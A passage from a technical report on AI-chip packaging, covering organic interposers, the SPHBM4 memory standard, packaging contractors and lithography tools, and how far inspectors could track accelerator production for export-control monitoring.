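| GUC demonstration, 2026 | 2,048, HBM4 | CoWoS, type unstated | 12 Gb/s | Working with real memory |
| Marvell's custom link | 1,024, custom | 9 organic layers | 32 Gb/s | Analysis |
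| Samsung's proposal | 2,048, HBM4E | 8 silicon layers | up to 12 Gb/s | Proposed design |

None of the organic designs with 2,048 wires is a commercial product. Nvidia's Rubin platform uses HBM4, but TechSearch International lists its packaging as CoWoS-L, which has silicon bridges. Amazon has not disclosed Trainium4's interposer. The fastest confirmed memory on an organic interposer in a shipping accelerator is therefore still Trainium3's HBM3E. GUC's test chip makes standard HBM4 on polymer look achievable, and TSMC has been preparing CoWoS-R for it since at least 2024, but there is no production data rate yet.

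### What a custom base die requires

Marvell's approach relaxes the demands on the interposer by making the base die more complex. A die that contains a memory controller and a 32 Gb/s link needs an advanced logic process. In 2024, TSMC offered 12- and 5-nanometre processes for HBM4 base dies. At 5 nanometres, the same circuits take up 39% of the area they need at 12 nanometres and use 35% of the power at the same speed. Tom's Hardware reports that custom HBM4E base dies could use processes as advanced as 3 nanometres. Shilov notes that memory factories were not equipped to make advanced logic dies economically, if at all. Unlike the other memory makers, Samsung also has its own logic factories.

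The controller also moves heat into the stack. In Samsung's thermal studies, which Ahmad and colleagues summarise, the main obstacle to cooling shifted as the base die used more power. Designers of custom base dies therefore have to solve a cooling problem that the interposer can't remove.

The memory maker must also cooperate. Its DRAM dies sit directly on the custom die, so the vertical connections must line up and the controller must issue commands with the right timing. Alphawave Semi says the interface designers, the DRAM maker and the customer must collaborate closely. Marvell has worked on its version with all three major HBM makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

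Nvidia's NVHBM follows the same plan. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) says that Marvell specified the architecture in more detail in December 2024, but that only Nvidia has a named customer. Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and up to 67% less area for the interface and its supporting circuits. Counterpoint considers only the area figure checkable, because it follows from the smaller number of pins. HBM4E was not yet shipping when Nvidia made the comparison.

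Nvidia plans a single standard version of NVHBM from several memory makers, so each customer would not have to develop its own. If this succeeds, custom stacks may become easier to buy. A buyer would still need a processor with the matching link, and the memory makers would know who was ordering the stacks.

A group that packaged chips in secret would have trouble using any of these designs. If it had diverted ordinary HBM4 stacks from the market, it could not replace their base dies, and it would have to route all 2,048 data wires. If it had enough polymer layers and matched the 8.6 Gb/s that Yang and colleagues measured for HBM3 on CoWoS-R, each stack would deliver 2.2 terabytes per second. That is about 22% less than a stack would deliver at 11 Gb/s, Nvidia's minimum for Rubin, and a little over half as much as Marvell's link delivers.

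## SPHBM4: a memory standard that needs no fine-pitch interposer

JEDEC's SPHBM4 (Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory) has a quarter as many data wires as HBM4, few enough for an ordinary package substrate. Marvell's link halves the number of data wires but still needs an interposer. SPHBM4 also has a published interface, so a processor designer does not have to develop a custom base die with a memory maker.

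JEDEC announced in December 2025 that the SPHBM4 standard was nearly complete. Its board approved the standard in June 2026, according to Mujtaba's *JEDEC Approves SPHBM4 to Break HBM's Costly Packaging Bottleneck*. JEDEC had published it as JESD330-4 by early July.

### Four bits on one wire

An SPHBM4 stack contains the same DRAM dies as HBM4, piled 4, 8, 12 or 16 high, so its maximum capacity is also 64 gigabytes. Only the base die is different. It performs 4:1 serialization, taking four bits that arrive side by side on four wires and sending them one after another on a single wire that runs four times as fast.

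According to Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, SPHBM4 keeps all 32 memory channels. Each still has 64 data wires inside the stack, but only 16 outside it. JEDEC groups the channels in fours to form eight quad channels, each with 64 external data wires instead of 256.

At HBM4's standard speed, a read works as follows:

1. The processor sends a command over the connections that the four channels in a quad channel share.
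2. The DRAM puts the requested data on the channel's 64 internal wires, at 8 Gb/s each.
3. The base die merges every four of these wires into one, which gives 16 external wires at 32 Gb/s.
4. The processor uses a read clock from the stack to time the incoming bits, then spreads them out again over slower internal wires.

For a write, the processor serializes the data and the base die converts it back to parallel form. Every channel stays connected, so the processor can still reach all of the DRAM.

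### Fitting the wires on the substrate

SPHBM4 supports bump pitches above 90 micrometres, which includes the roughly 100 micrometres that current substrates use. At a 100-micrometre pitch, its 512 data bumps need only about 5 square millimetres, a quarter of the area of an HBM4 interface. That leaves plenty of room for power, ground, clocks and commands, even if the interface is smaller than HBM4's.

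The traces fit as well. The 512 data traces need two layers along 8 millimetres of edge at a substrate's 21-micrometre pitch, where HBM4 would need six. Designers may prefer wider traces for such fast signals. If the traces are 30 micrometres wide with equal gaps, 133 fit in a layer and the data traces fill four layers. The substrate under Trainium3 has twenty build-up layers, so needing four is not extreme.

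SPHBM4 also allows up to 20 millimetres of wire between the processor and the stack, about three times the 6.5 millimetres that Marvell gives for a standard HBM connection, so stacks no longer have to sit right against the processor. In Electronic Design, Kevin Donnelly of Eliyan estimates that three stacks could serve a 25-millimetre die edge that has room for only two on silicon, because the traces can run further and at an angle. Eliyan develops links between chips, so it has an interest in promoting this approach.

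Donnelly adds that the processor may stay on silicon even when the memory moves to the substrate, for example to join two large processor dies. The package would then still need silicon, but the piece could be much smaller.

### Bandwidth against HBM4 and HBM4E

JEDEC specifies speeds from 22.4 to 46 gigatransfers per second (GT/s). Each transfer carries one bit per wire, so these are the same as data rates per pin in Gb/s. The bandwidth formula gives:

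SPHBM4, slowest: 512 wires × 22.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,434 gigabytes per second

SPHBM4, fastest: 512 wires × 46 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,944 gigabytes per second

The next table shows how fast SPHBM4 would have to run to match a stack with the full 2,048 wires. The 11 Gb/s row uses Nvidia's minimum for Rubin, and the last row uses the speed of the HBM4E samples that SK hynix began shipping in June, according to TrendForce (2026).

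| Memory with 2,048 data wires | Data rate per pin | Bandwidth per stack | SPHBM4 rate needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, standard rate | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s | 32 Gb/s |
| HBM4 for Rubin | 11 Gb/s | 2,816 GB/s | 44 Gb/s |
| HBM4E | 12.8 Gb/s | 3,277 GB/s | 51.2 Gb/s |
| HBM4E, SK hynix samples | 16 Gb/s | 4,096 GB/s | 64 Gb/s |

SPHBM4 can therefore match HBM4 but not HBM4E. For the model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, an accelerator with eight stacks would read all the weights in 8.5 milliseconds with HBM4 at 8 Gb/s and in 5.3 milliseconds with HBM4E at 12.8 Gb/s. With SPHBM4, it would take 12.2 milliseconds at its lowest speed and 5.9 milliseconds at its highest.

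Tom's Hardware expects that the first SPHBM4 products are unlikely to reach the highest speed. Serialization does not speed up the DRAM, which would have to supply 11.5 Gb/s on each internal wire to keep a 46 Gb/s interface busy. That is well above HBM4's standard rate, though *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026) notes that memory makers already exceed 10 Gb/s.

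Extra stacks could make up some of the difference. If Donnelly's layout works, three SPHBM4 stacks at 32 Gb/s would deliver 6.1 terabytes per second along a 25-millimetre edge, compared with 4.1 for two HBM4 stacks at 8 Gb/s and 6.6 for two HBM4E stacks at 12.8 Gb/s. The buyer would have to pay for a third stack of scarce DRAM.

### Faster circuits at both ends

At 46 Gb/s, each bit lasts 22 picoseconds, compared with 125 at HBM4's standard rate. HBM4's slow, wide interface can use simple circuits, but SPHBM4 needs several features of long-distance data links, including equalisation and lane training. Lane training adjusts the timing of each wire before use, because small differences in wire length matter at this speed. The stack and the processor also exchange separate read and write clocks, each sent over a pair of wires with opposite voltages to reject noise.

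Errors need more attention too. At 2,048 gigabytes per second, a link with a hypothetical error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ would make an error about once a minute. SPHBM4 protects commands and addresses with forward error correction, in which the sender adds check bits that let the receiver repair a damaged message without asking for it again. Separate signals carry error-correction codes for the data and report faults.

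Yogananda and Li found that a fast link between the processor and the base die adds about twice its one-way delay to a memory access when the memory is otherwise idle, because the request and the returning data each have to cross it. Little of the delay comes from the wire. A signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 20 millimetres in 0.13 nanoseconds. Sending four bits in a row at 32 Gb/s takes another 0.125 nanoseconds. Most of the rest comes from the circuits, which Tom's Hardware expects to add a few nanoseconds. The narrow link that Yogananda and Li simulated, which ran over a silicon interposer, added at least 20 nanoseconds.

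Tom's Hardware warns that this could hurt inference, the running of a trained model, which benefits from low latency. The effect should be small when the processor is reading weights, because the order of the reads is known in advance and the processor can request them early. It must keep about 41 kilobytes more data in transit from each stack to hide an extra 20 nanoseconds at 2,048 gigabytes per second. Programs would suffer more if the address of each read depends on the result of the previous one.

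SPHBM4 needs a more complex base die that probably costs more than the one in ordinary HBM4, so the savings on packaging also have to cover that difference. Tom's Hardware thinks foundries could probably manufacture the die without trouble, but is less sure that memory makers can design one with good power efficiency. The processor also needs a matching circuit, so SPHBM4 won't work with an existing accelerator that has only an HBM4 interface.

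### Energy on coarse and fine wires

No published measurements settle whether SPHBM4 uses more energy per bit than HBM4. Faster links usually use more, and serializing the data takes additional energy, but SPHBM4 has only a quarter as many drivers and receivers. JEDEC fixes SPHBM4's interface voltage at 0.75 volts, within the 0.7 to 0.9 volts that memory makers can choose for HBM4, so the voltage doesn't show which standard uses more energy either.

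The difference in power may be modest. Yogananda and Li estimate that narrow links use 1.2 picojoules per useful bit and wide links use 0.9. At 2,048 gigabytes per second, the difference would be about 5 watts per stack, or 39 watts for an accelerator with eight stacks.

Coarse wires can also save energy over longer distances. The link model *CLIPGen* put the crossover between silicon and organic wiring at about 10 millimetres. It compares a silicon interposer with bumps 25 micrometres apart and an organic substrate with bumps 112.64 micrometres apart, both at 48 Gb/s per wire. The organic link's larger bumps use 63 femtojoules per bit at any distance, compared with 4.5 for silicon, but its wires have far less resistance. In the model's reference values, a silicon trace 3 micrometres wide has a resistance of 1.04 ohms per millimetre, and an organic trace 30 micrometres wide has 0.036.

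| Modelled energy at 25 mm, 48 Gb/s | Organic substrate | Silicon interposer |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm process | 0.41 pJ/bit | 0.83 pJ/bit |
| TSMC 65 nm process | 0.63 pJ/bit | 1.76 pJ/bit |

These results support organic wiring for long, fast links, but they do not show that SPHBM4 is better than HBM4. HBM4's wires on silicon are shorter than 10 millimetres and run at about a sixth of the modelled speed. The model covers UCIe links built on 16- to 65-nanometre processes. Its energy total includes the transmitter, wire, termination and receiver, but not the serializers or error correction that SPHBM4 needs. For a group of 16 wires over 30 millimetres, the model gives about 0.77 picojoules per bit on the 16-nanometre process, so the single-wire figure in the table is probably too low for a whole interface.

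*CLIPGen* also treats each wire as a chain of resistors and capacitors and leaves out inductance, on the grounds that the links are much shorter than a tenth of the signal's wavelength. But at 48 Gb/s the relevant frequency is 24 gigahertz, where a signal travelling at half the speed of light has a wavelength of only about 6 millimetres. Links of 10 or 25 millimetres are longer than that, so reflections and other wave effects matter, and the true crossover could be some distance from 10 millimetres. *CLIPGen* leaves higher data rates, "where inductance matters", to future work.

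A working UCIe prototype, used to calibrate the model, is better evidence that the speed is feasible. It ran at 48 Gb/s per wire over 30 mm of standard package, faster and further than SPHBM4 requires. But it carried 1.24 Tb/s per millimetre of die edge, and Donnelly's three stacks would need about 2 Tb/s per millimetre at 32 Gb/s per wire. An SPHBM4 designer would therefore have to pack fast wires more tightly than the prototype did.

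A shorter link can save power in other ways. Peddie (2026), in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*, reports that the newest version of UCIe has an optional mode that cuts link power by 30 to 80% at 64 Gb/s. The mode requires the chips to be made on similar processes, share supply voltages and sit less than about 5 millimetres apart. A designer who uses SPHBM4's full 20 millimetres to fit extra stacks places them too far away for savings of this kind.

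### No announced products so far

No memory maker appears to have announced an SPHBM4 product. Samsung and SK hynix presented their plans for future HBM at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, but focused on other problems, the Korean newspaper ET News reported (이 (2026), in *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시*). SK hynix concentrated on heat and warpage in stacks of 16 or more layers. Samsung wants to move the memory controller into the base die, then add sensors and some computing, and eventually stack the memory directly on the processor. That last design, zHBM, would also remove the interposer, but with very fine copper-to-copper bonding instead of coarse wiring.

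SPHBM4 also has a new competitor in UCIe.mem, a memory protocol included in UCIe 4.0, which was released in November 2026. UCIe.mem places the controller in a separate chip beside or under the memory. That chip can manage HBM or cheaper DRAM and connects to the processor through existing UCIe circuits. Peddie gives a bandwidth of about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of die edge. That is some 16 times the density of the prototype on a standard package, so Peddie is presumably assuming much finer packaging.

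Before the standard came out, Tom's Hardware argued that SPHBM4 could still be cheaper than custom HBM4E with UCIe or proprietary links, because a common standard would let manufacturers spread the design cost over more units. The publication was less optimistic about graphics cards, where one SPHBM4 stack might cost more than the many ordinary memory chips it replaced. HBM4E will remain faster for flagship AI accelerators. The most likely early users of SPHBM4 are therefore designers who want HBM-class bandwidth but cannot get advanced packaging or do not want to pay for it.

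### What monitors could still count

If such products arrive, an inspector who monitors only interposer production will miss them. An assembler could solder the processor and the memory stacks to the same substrate, using bumps about as coarse as those under ordinary processors. Far more contractors can do this than can do interposer work.

SPHBM4 memory would still be easy to locate at its source, because only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can make HBM4 DRAM stacks. Each SPHBM4 stack also needs a base die that fits no other product. For HBM4E, Micron and SK hynix work with TSMC on base dies, while Samsung's own foundry makes its base die on a 4-nanometre process. If the companies keep these arrangements for SPHBM4, monitors could compare the number of base dies leaving the two foundries with the number of finished stacks leaving the three memory makers, and investigate any large mismatch.

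Monitors would lose the second count, at the packaging plant. A million stacks could supply 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each or 250,000 with four, and monitors would have to follow the stacks to many assemblers to find out which. This would be harder if SPHBM4 were also used in network equipment or ordinary servers, because a buyer could more easily claim that a shipment had nothing to do with AI.

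The new standard would not help a group that had diverted ordinary HBM4 stacks, because those stacks keep the wide interface that needs a fine-pitch interposer. To avoid the interposer, the group would have to obtain SPHBM4 stacks.

### Whether Chinese chip designers could benefit

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese companies such as Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, which cannot use TSMC's manufacturing or packaging, could gain more from SPHBM4 than American ones. It says that Chinese packaging contractors have no equivalent of CoWoS, while assembly on organic substrates suits China's existing industry. A narrower interface also leaves more of the processor for computing, which matters most to designers limited to older processes with larger transistors.

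The main obstacle for Chinese designers is the memory. China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, can barely make HBM2E, and only the three foreign companies can supply HBM4 dies. Chinese designers would also find a 46 Gb/s circuit very difficult to build. SPHBM4 would remove their need for a fine-pitch interposer, but the memory obstacle would remain until a Chinese company can make competitive DRAM stacks.

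The same technique could work with older memory, however. An HBM2E stack has 1,024 data wires at 3.2 Gb/s. With 4:1 serialization, it would need only 256 wires at 12.8 Gb/s, which is far easier to achieve than 46 Gb/s, and would still deliver 410 gigabytes per second. No standard covers such a stack, and its maker would have to design both the base die and the matching circuit in the processor. But eight such stacks would provide 3.3 terabytes per second on an ordinary substrate, slightly more than Trainium2 has.

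## Who besides TSMC can make these interposers

No SPHBM4 stacks are on sale yet, so a packager who wants HBM today still needs fine wiring under the chips. Outside TSMC, the main candidates are outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package other firms' chips. Four of them offer polymer interposers with lines 2 micrometres wide or less: ASE and SPIL in Taiwan, which share a parent company; JCET in China; and Amkor, an American company that does much of its advanced packaging in South Korea.

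Printing the lines is the easiest step, since a test package can carry dummy chips and its maker can throw away the failures. Getting a package with working HBM through a customer's qualification tests is harder, and making thousands of them with few losses is harder still. All four firms have printed 2-micrometre lines, and ASE, Amkor and JCET report volume production of multi-chip packages with polymer wiring. But none of the four appears to have named an accelerator that it ships with HBM on a purely organic interposer, or to have published a measured HBM data rate for its wiring.

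| Company and platform | Finest line/space | Layers | Chips first or last | HBM | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE, FOCoS | 1.5/1.5 µm | Up to 5 | Both | Test package with two stacks | Chips-first version in production since 2016 |
| SPIL, FO-MCM | 2/2 µm | 6 | Both | Simulated links | Test package passed reliability tests by 2022 |
| Amkor, S-SWIFT | 2/2 µm | Up to 4 in 2020 | Last | Test package | Volume production since 2025 |
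| JCET, XDFOI | 2/2 µm | Not stated | Last | Offered to customers | Volume production since about 2023 |

### ASE and SPIL

ASE has the longest production record. According to Chip Scale Review (2022), the company has mass-produced the chips-first version of FOCoS (Fan-Out Chip on Substrate) since 2016, but had difficulty with more than six layers or with lines finer than 1/1 µm. In November 2022, ASE (2022) announced that FOCoS could have up to five layers at 1.5/1.5 µm in a 34 by 50 mm module, and recommended the chips-last version for HBM.

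Years of chips-first production only partly prepare a manufacturer for chips-last assembly, which adds a microbump bonding step. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry*, chips-last assembly allows finer lines and larger packages and causes fewer problems with dies shifting out of place.

ASE's *FOCoS* page describes a chips-last test package that connects one processor and two HBM stacks with 2/2 µm line/space wiring. Each interposer in Amazon's Trainium3 carries the same parts. ASE's largest module, at 1,700 square millimetres, has about twice the area of Amazon's interposer, though Amazon uses six layers. ASE had therefore come close to Amazon's geometry by 2022. The page gives no data rate for the memory, so the test package shows that ASE can attach HBM but not how fast the stacks can run.

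Five layers should be enough for HBM3. At 1.5/1.5 µm there are 333 tracks per millimetre, so the 1,700 signals of an HBM3 interface fit in two layers on a 6-millimetre edge, even with a ground trace beside each signal. Two ground layers and a power layer, as in SPIL's shielded design, bring the total to five. HBM4, with 3,400 signals on an 8-millimetre edge, would need three signal layers and seven layers in all, so ASE would have to add layers or leave out some of the shielding. ASE also sells a version of FOCoS that avoids this tradeoff by using an embedded silicon bridge at 0.6/0.6 µm, but that version still requires some silicon.

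SPIL has built a larger organic module than ASE's. *Large-size multi-layered fan-out RDL multi-chip module packaging* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a chips-last test package with three logic dies on six layers at 2/2 µm. The module covers 2,000 square millimetres, more than twice the area of one Trainium3 interposer, which also has six layers. It passed 1,000 temperature cycles, humidity tests and long high-temperature storage tests, but it contained no HBM.

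The main difficulty was warpage. SPIL replaced the glass carrier with one that was 30% thicker and expanded less when heated, which reduced the warpage of six-layer wafers by 39%. A chips-first version warped more and was missing some copper traces near the edge of the wafer. In a six-layer simulation, stress in the top layer was 90% higher in the chips-first version, because the chips-last version has resin under the chips that absorbs some of the stress.

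Kao and colleagues report a yield above 98.5% for the chips-last wiring, while the chips-first yield fell as the number of layers rose from two to five. If the 98.5% applies to complete interposers with five or six layers, the yield per layer was about 99.7%, well above the 98% assumed earlier. However, they attribute the high yield to being able to test the wiring before bonding the chips, so the figure may leave out interposers that failed this test. It also comes from a development project, where engineers can give each wafer more attention than a factory would.

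A chips-last packager can also make the interposers before the chips arrive, which SPIL presents as a way to deliver sooner. A plant could therefore stockpile blank interposers and need only the bonding, moulding and final assembly steps once it had processors and memory.

Chip Scale Review (2023) describes SPIL's later work on fan-out packages with HBM. The HBM3 eye diagrams that Shih and colleagues published that year came from simulations. Executives from ASE, SPIL and Amkor all endorsed Marvell's qualified package, which has four HBM stacks on six organic layers. Their endorsements are the best hint that an OSAT has gone beyond such studies, but the package may well be Trainium2, which TSMC makes.

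### Amkor's path from test package to production

Amkor's experience shows how long the later steps can take. In 2020, Scott and colleagues tested a package whose chips had no working circuits. The chips were wired into long chains so that engineers could detect a broken connection by its higher resistance. Scott and colleagues assessed HBM only by simulation. *High density fan out packaging with fine pitch embedded trace RDL* describes a later test version that joined a processor to HBM and passed the standard reliability tests.

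By early 2024, Amkor had qualified its high-density fan-out modules internally, but some customers' products were still being qualified, according to Chip Scale Review's *Readying the supply chain for chiplets and heterogeneous integration* (2024). The first such product reached volume production in 2025 (TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026)), and Amkor expected another in the last quarter of that year (AllMind's *Q3 2025 Amkor Technology Inc Earnings Call* (2025)). Amkor took about five years to go from a published test package to volume production, even though it already knew how to assemble HBM packages on silicon interposers. Some of the delay probably came from waiting for customers, so a packager with guaranteed orders might be faster.

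Production has grown since then. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, told investors in 2026 that five customers had ten high-density fan-out projects under way and that four products would launch during the year. The largest is a data-centre CPU, which began its production ramp in the second quarter (transcript in StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). This is good evidence that Amkor can make organic interposers in volume, but probably not that it can make them for HBM, because most server CPUs use ordinary memory modules instead.

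Customers also continue to order silicon interposers. Engel counted 11 customers for Amkor's 2.5D packages, the company's term for packages with silicon interposers, and also expected four launches of that type in 2026. *What Does Amkor Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports that two of them were still waiting to begin volume production in the fourth quarter. Amkor's computing revenue in the third quarter was about $518 million, up 37% from a year earlier, but this covers every kind of computing package, so the organic share could be small.

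Scott and colleagues give a density of 140 to 180 signal wires per millimetre per layer for Amkor's process at 2/2 µm, against 250 to 400 for silicon. The formula used earlier gives 250 at this pitch. Amkor's figure is lower because the pads that connect one layer to the next are 16 µm wide, compared with 2 µm in silicon. At that density, HBM4 needs three or four signal layers on an 8-millimetre edge even without ground traces, so Amkor's four-layer interposer of 2020 would have had little or no room left for ground and power. It could have held an unshielded HBM3 interface at almost any density in Amkor's range, because 1,700 signals in two layers on a 6-millimetre edge need about 142 wires per millimetre per layer.

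Amkor is expanding in several countries, including Vietnam, Portugal and Taiwan. In South Korea, a new assembly and test building at Songdo is due by the end of 2026, and extra space at Gwangju should serve data-centre products from 2028. Amkor is also building a plant in Peoria, Arizona, which Amkor (2026) says will package and test next-generation chips. Customers have committed to all of the plant's first phase, but Amkor expects it to be underused in 2028 while production increases. The company put its total capital spending for 2026 at about $2.5 billion. As of July, it had assigned 30 to 35% of the budget to high-density fan-out, testing and other advanced packaging, which would be $750 million to $875 million.

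Amkor is also moving production of phone modules from Korea to Vietnam to free up factory space for computing products. An inspector who looked only for new buildings would miss this added capacity. Amkor competes with TSMC, but some of its capacity will be tied to TSMC under a ten-year packaging agreement the two companies signed in 2026.

### How much organic capacity China has

JCET's own announcements suggest that this Chinese contractor has an equivalent of CoWoS, although Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese contractor does. JCET (2023) announced in January 2023 that its XDFOI platform had entered high-volume manufacturing, with packages for foreign customers' 4-nanometre chips. Its *High Performance Computing* page now describes the platform as in "stable mass production". XDFOI sets the chips on an RDL interposer with lines and gaps down to 2 micrometres and bumps 40 micrometres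 apart, which is within the usual range for this kind of interposer. JCET lists HBM among the chips that XDFOI can carry.

Both accounts can be largely right, because XDFOI covers a range of designs and JCET does not say that the packages it ships have 2-micrometre lines. It also does not name a product with HBM or give a yield. A customer looking for a CoWoS equivalent wants a supplier that already assembles large processors with several memory stacks, and JCET has not shown that it does.

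Size is another limit. Almost four years ago, JCET gave its largest package area as about 1,500 square millimetres, though it may make larger ones now. If that figure refers to the whole package, it is about half the area of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 accelerator that measures 55 by 55 millimetres, and less than a third of Blackwell's, at 70 by 76 (Vardaman (2025), in *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*). If it refers to the interposer, it almost matches the A100's, which is roughly 1,600 square millimetres and carries six memory stacks. JCET could then already make an interposer big enough for an older accelerator, or for one half of a Trainium package.

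The evidence for Tongfu, another large Chinese contractor, is weaker. According to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" chiplet and "2D+" packaging. The Chinese verb translated as "deploying", *buju*, can also mean positioning oneself to enter a field. Tongfu gave no line width, layer count or product.

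Wilcox argues that Tongfu has a foundation to build on, because the American chip designer AMD gave it a permanent licence in 2016 to the packaging technology used at plants in Suzhou and Penang. Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, is an important Tongfu customer. But the licence covers the processes for mounting chips on package substrates. A packager needs these processes before it can make interposers, but they do not include interposer production itself. AMD relies on TSMC to package its own MI300X accelerator.

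A Chinese securities report from the same month also points to a shortage, naming packaging, not chip fabrication, as the main limit on the supply of AI chips. JCET may have the process but too few production lines, or too little experience with HBM, to meet demand. China most likely has at least one firm able to make organic interposers at 2/2 µm, but no proven volume source of organic packages with HBM.

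### RDL interposers' share of the market

Organic interposers without silicon bridges are still uncommon in AI accelerators. Vardaman, of the consultancy TechSearch International, listed a dozen large data-centre chips in 2025, of which only Trainium2 used CoWoS-R. Most of the others used silicon interposers or silicon bridges.

In Saroha (2026), *Heterogeneous integration at scale*, the market-research firm Yole forecasts that RDL and moulded interposers will take share from silicon ones. It also expects revenue from high-end packaging to rise from about $12 billion in 2025 to $47 billion in 2031, or about 26% a year. That revenue includes stacked memory such as HBM, so interposers account for only part of it.

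Silicon interposers could lose share without accelerators using less silicon wiring. Moulded interposers, which have a body of moulding compound, appear to include CoWoS-L, which contains silicon bridges and which Nvidia uses for both Blackwell and Rubin. If moulded interposers take most of the lost share, chip designers will have replaced large pieces of silicon with small ones, and packagers will still need a supplier with chip-factory tools. Yole's RDL category, which includes CoWoS-R, is a better measure of how far the industry can do without those tools.

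Growth in RDL interposers would not necessarily benefit the packaging contractors (OSATs). Saroha identifies TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the main competitors in the most advanced packaging, and places the OSATs mostly in the low and middle ranges. Amazon's chips alone could raise the RDL share considerably, even if TSMC did all the work.

### From round wafers to large panels

The list of possible makers could grow as interposers move from wafers to rectangular panels. Large rectangles leave much of a round wafer unused. The largest interposers that TSMC makes in silicon are about 2,700 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer holds 16 square interposers of that size, which cover 61% of its area. A panel of 300 by 400 millimetres has 1.7 times the area of the wafer and holds 35. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, a common format for circuit boards, holds 81. These counts ignore edge margins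 and the width of the saw cuts.

Making interposers on panels also requires different equipment. Packagers usually spin liquid polymer onto a wafer. On a rectangular panel, Scott and colleagues note, it may be cheaper to laminate the polymer as a film under vacuum, spray it on, or spread it through a long slit. Circuit-board makers already laminate films onto panels, and display makers use slit coaters on large sheets of glass. Both industries therefore have relevant machines and staff, although most of their products have much coarser lines than HBM requires.

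Japanese companies have made some of the finest lines on panels. Dai Nippon Printing, which also supplies the display industry, used panels to make the 2-micrometre-pitch wiring that Kudo and colleagues studied. *Ultra high density RDL on glass core substrate for heterogenous integration* reports copper lines 1 micrometre wide and 1 micrometre apart, about three times as tall as they are wide, and wiring at the same pitch on glass panels of 300 by 400 millimetres. The intended product has a logic die surrounded by four HBM stacks, but the published results cover only the wiring. In September 2025, the materials company Resonac announced JOINT3, a group of 27 firms developing organic interposers on panels of 515 by 510 millimetres, with a prototype line planned for 2026.

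The established packagers are also moving to panels. TSMC is developing CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), with a pilot line expected in 2026 and volume production in about 2028 or 2029, according to press reports in 2025. ASE said in early 2025 that it would spend $200 million on a panel line in Kaohsiung and start trial production by the end of that year. Neither appears to have shipped an HBM accelerator on a panel-made interposer so far.

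Warpage is likely to slow them down. At the same curvature, a sheet 510 millimetres long bows 2.9 times as much as one 300 millimetres long. Saroha warns that lithography machines will have to print finer lines on large, warped surfaces while keeping each layer aligned with the one below. A single failed processing step can also ruin 81 interposers instead of 16. If the failure happens after bonding, the processors and memory stacks on them are lost too.

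A display or circuit-board company would have to learn to pattern 2-micrometre lines over a large area, and then either learn to bond HBM or sell its interposers to a firm that can. Selling them is easier, and would split the work between two sites. One would have panel equipment but no AI chips, while the other would receive finished interposers and need no fine-line lithography.

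## Can the lithography and plating tools be counted?

Few companies make the machines for polymer interposers, so monitors could probably list most of the machines. But the list would be of little help in finding hidden production, because makers of phone chips, displays and circuit boards own similar machines and a secret plant would need very few. By a rough estimate, two to eight lithography machines and two to six plating machines could produce the interposers for a million chips like Trainium3 in a year. One Chinese company had delivered 500 lithography machines by August 2025.

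### Machines that print the pattern

A stepper shines light through a mask and a lens to print one rectangle of the wafer, called a field, then moves the wafer and prints the next. Packaging steppers use ultraviolet light from a mercury lamp, often only the i-line, which has a wavelength of 365 nanometres. Two approximate formulas describe the lens:

finest line = 0.6 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

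depth of focus = wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. *FPA-5520iV / HR Option / LF Option / LF2 Option* gives a range of 0.15 to 0.18 for the basic version of Canon's packaging stepper. At 0.15, the formulas give a line width of about 1.5 µm, which matches Canon's stated resolution, and a depth of focus of 16 µm. The image therefore stays sharp through 5 µm of resist, even if the wafer is not quite flat.

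The i-line steppers in chip factories typically have numerical apertures of 0.5 or more. They print finer lines but stay in focus over only about 1.5 µm, so they work poorly with thick resist. Monitors could leave most of them out of the count.

Large exposure fields are less of a restriction than they seem. Canon's basic model prints 52 by 34 millimetres at once, enough for two interposers of Trainium3's size side by side. An interposer too large for that field would need an option with a field of 52 by 68 millimetres. The newest option joins four exposures to cover 100 by 100 millimetres, according to AEI's *Canon Releases New Stepper Option for 3D Chip Packaging*.

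Canon has several competitors. The American company Veeco sells the AP300, a stepper launched in 2004, according to 3D InCites. The German company SUSS makes a scanner, which moves the mask and wafer continuously past the lens. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates chip-factory lithography, shipped its first packaging scanner in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce's *Chip Tool Giants Accelerate Advanced Packaging Push* (2026)). For panels, Onto Innovation offers a stepper that exposes an area of 250 by 250 millimetres in one shot, so four shots nearly cover a standard panel. Ushio, a Japanese lamp and equipment maker, sells steppers for package substrates.

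Direct-write machines use a computer-controlled light beam instead of a mask, so they can adjust the pattern for each wafer. The Chinese company CFMEE (Circuit Fabology Microelectronics Equipment) sells one for redistribution layers, the WLP2000, for about RMB 15 million to 20 million. TrendForce's *China Breaks Into Panel-level Packaging* (2026) cites a report that CFMEE has shipped batches to JCET and Tongfu and that the machine has entered TSMC's supply chain. EV Group makes a direct-write system for high-volume packaging (EV Group, 2025). Nikon planned to release one for panels in its 2026 financial year, according to TechPowerUp's *Nikon Announces Development of a Digital Lithography System With 1.0 Micron Resolution*.

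Direct writing also removes a possible source of information for monitors, because it uses no masks. A stepper needs a mask for each pattern, and an outside mask maker would see the interposer's layout.

The table lists machines that can print 2/2 µm lines. The ASML field size comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging*, and the Veeco resolution from Veeco's *AP 200/300 Stepper for Advanced Packaging, RF and MEMS* (2020).

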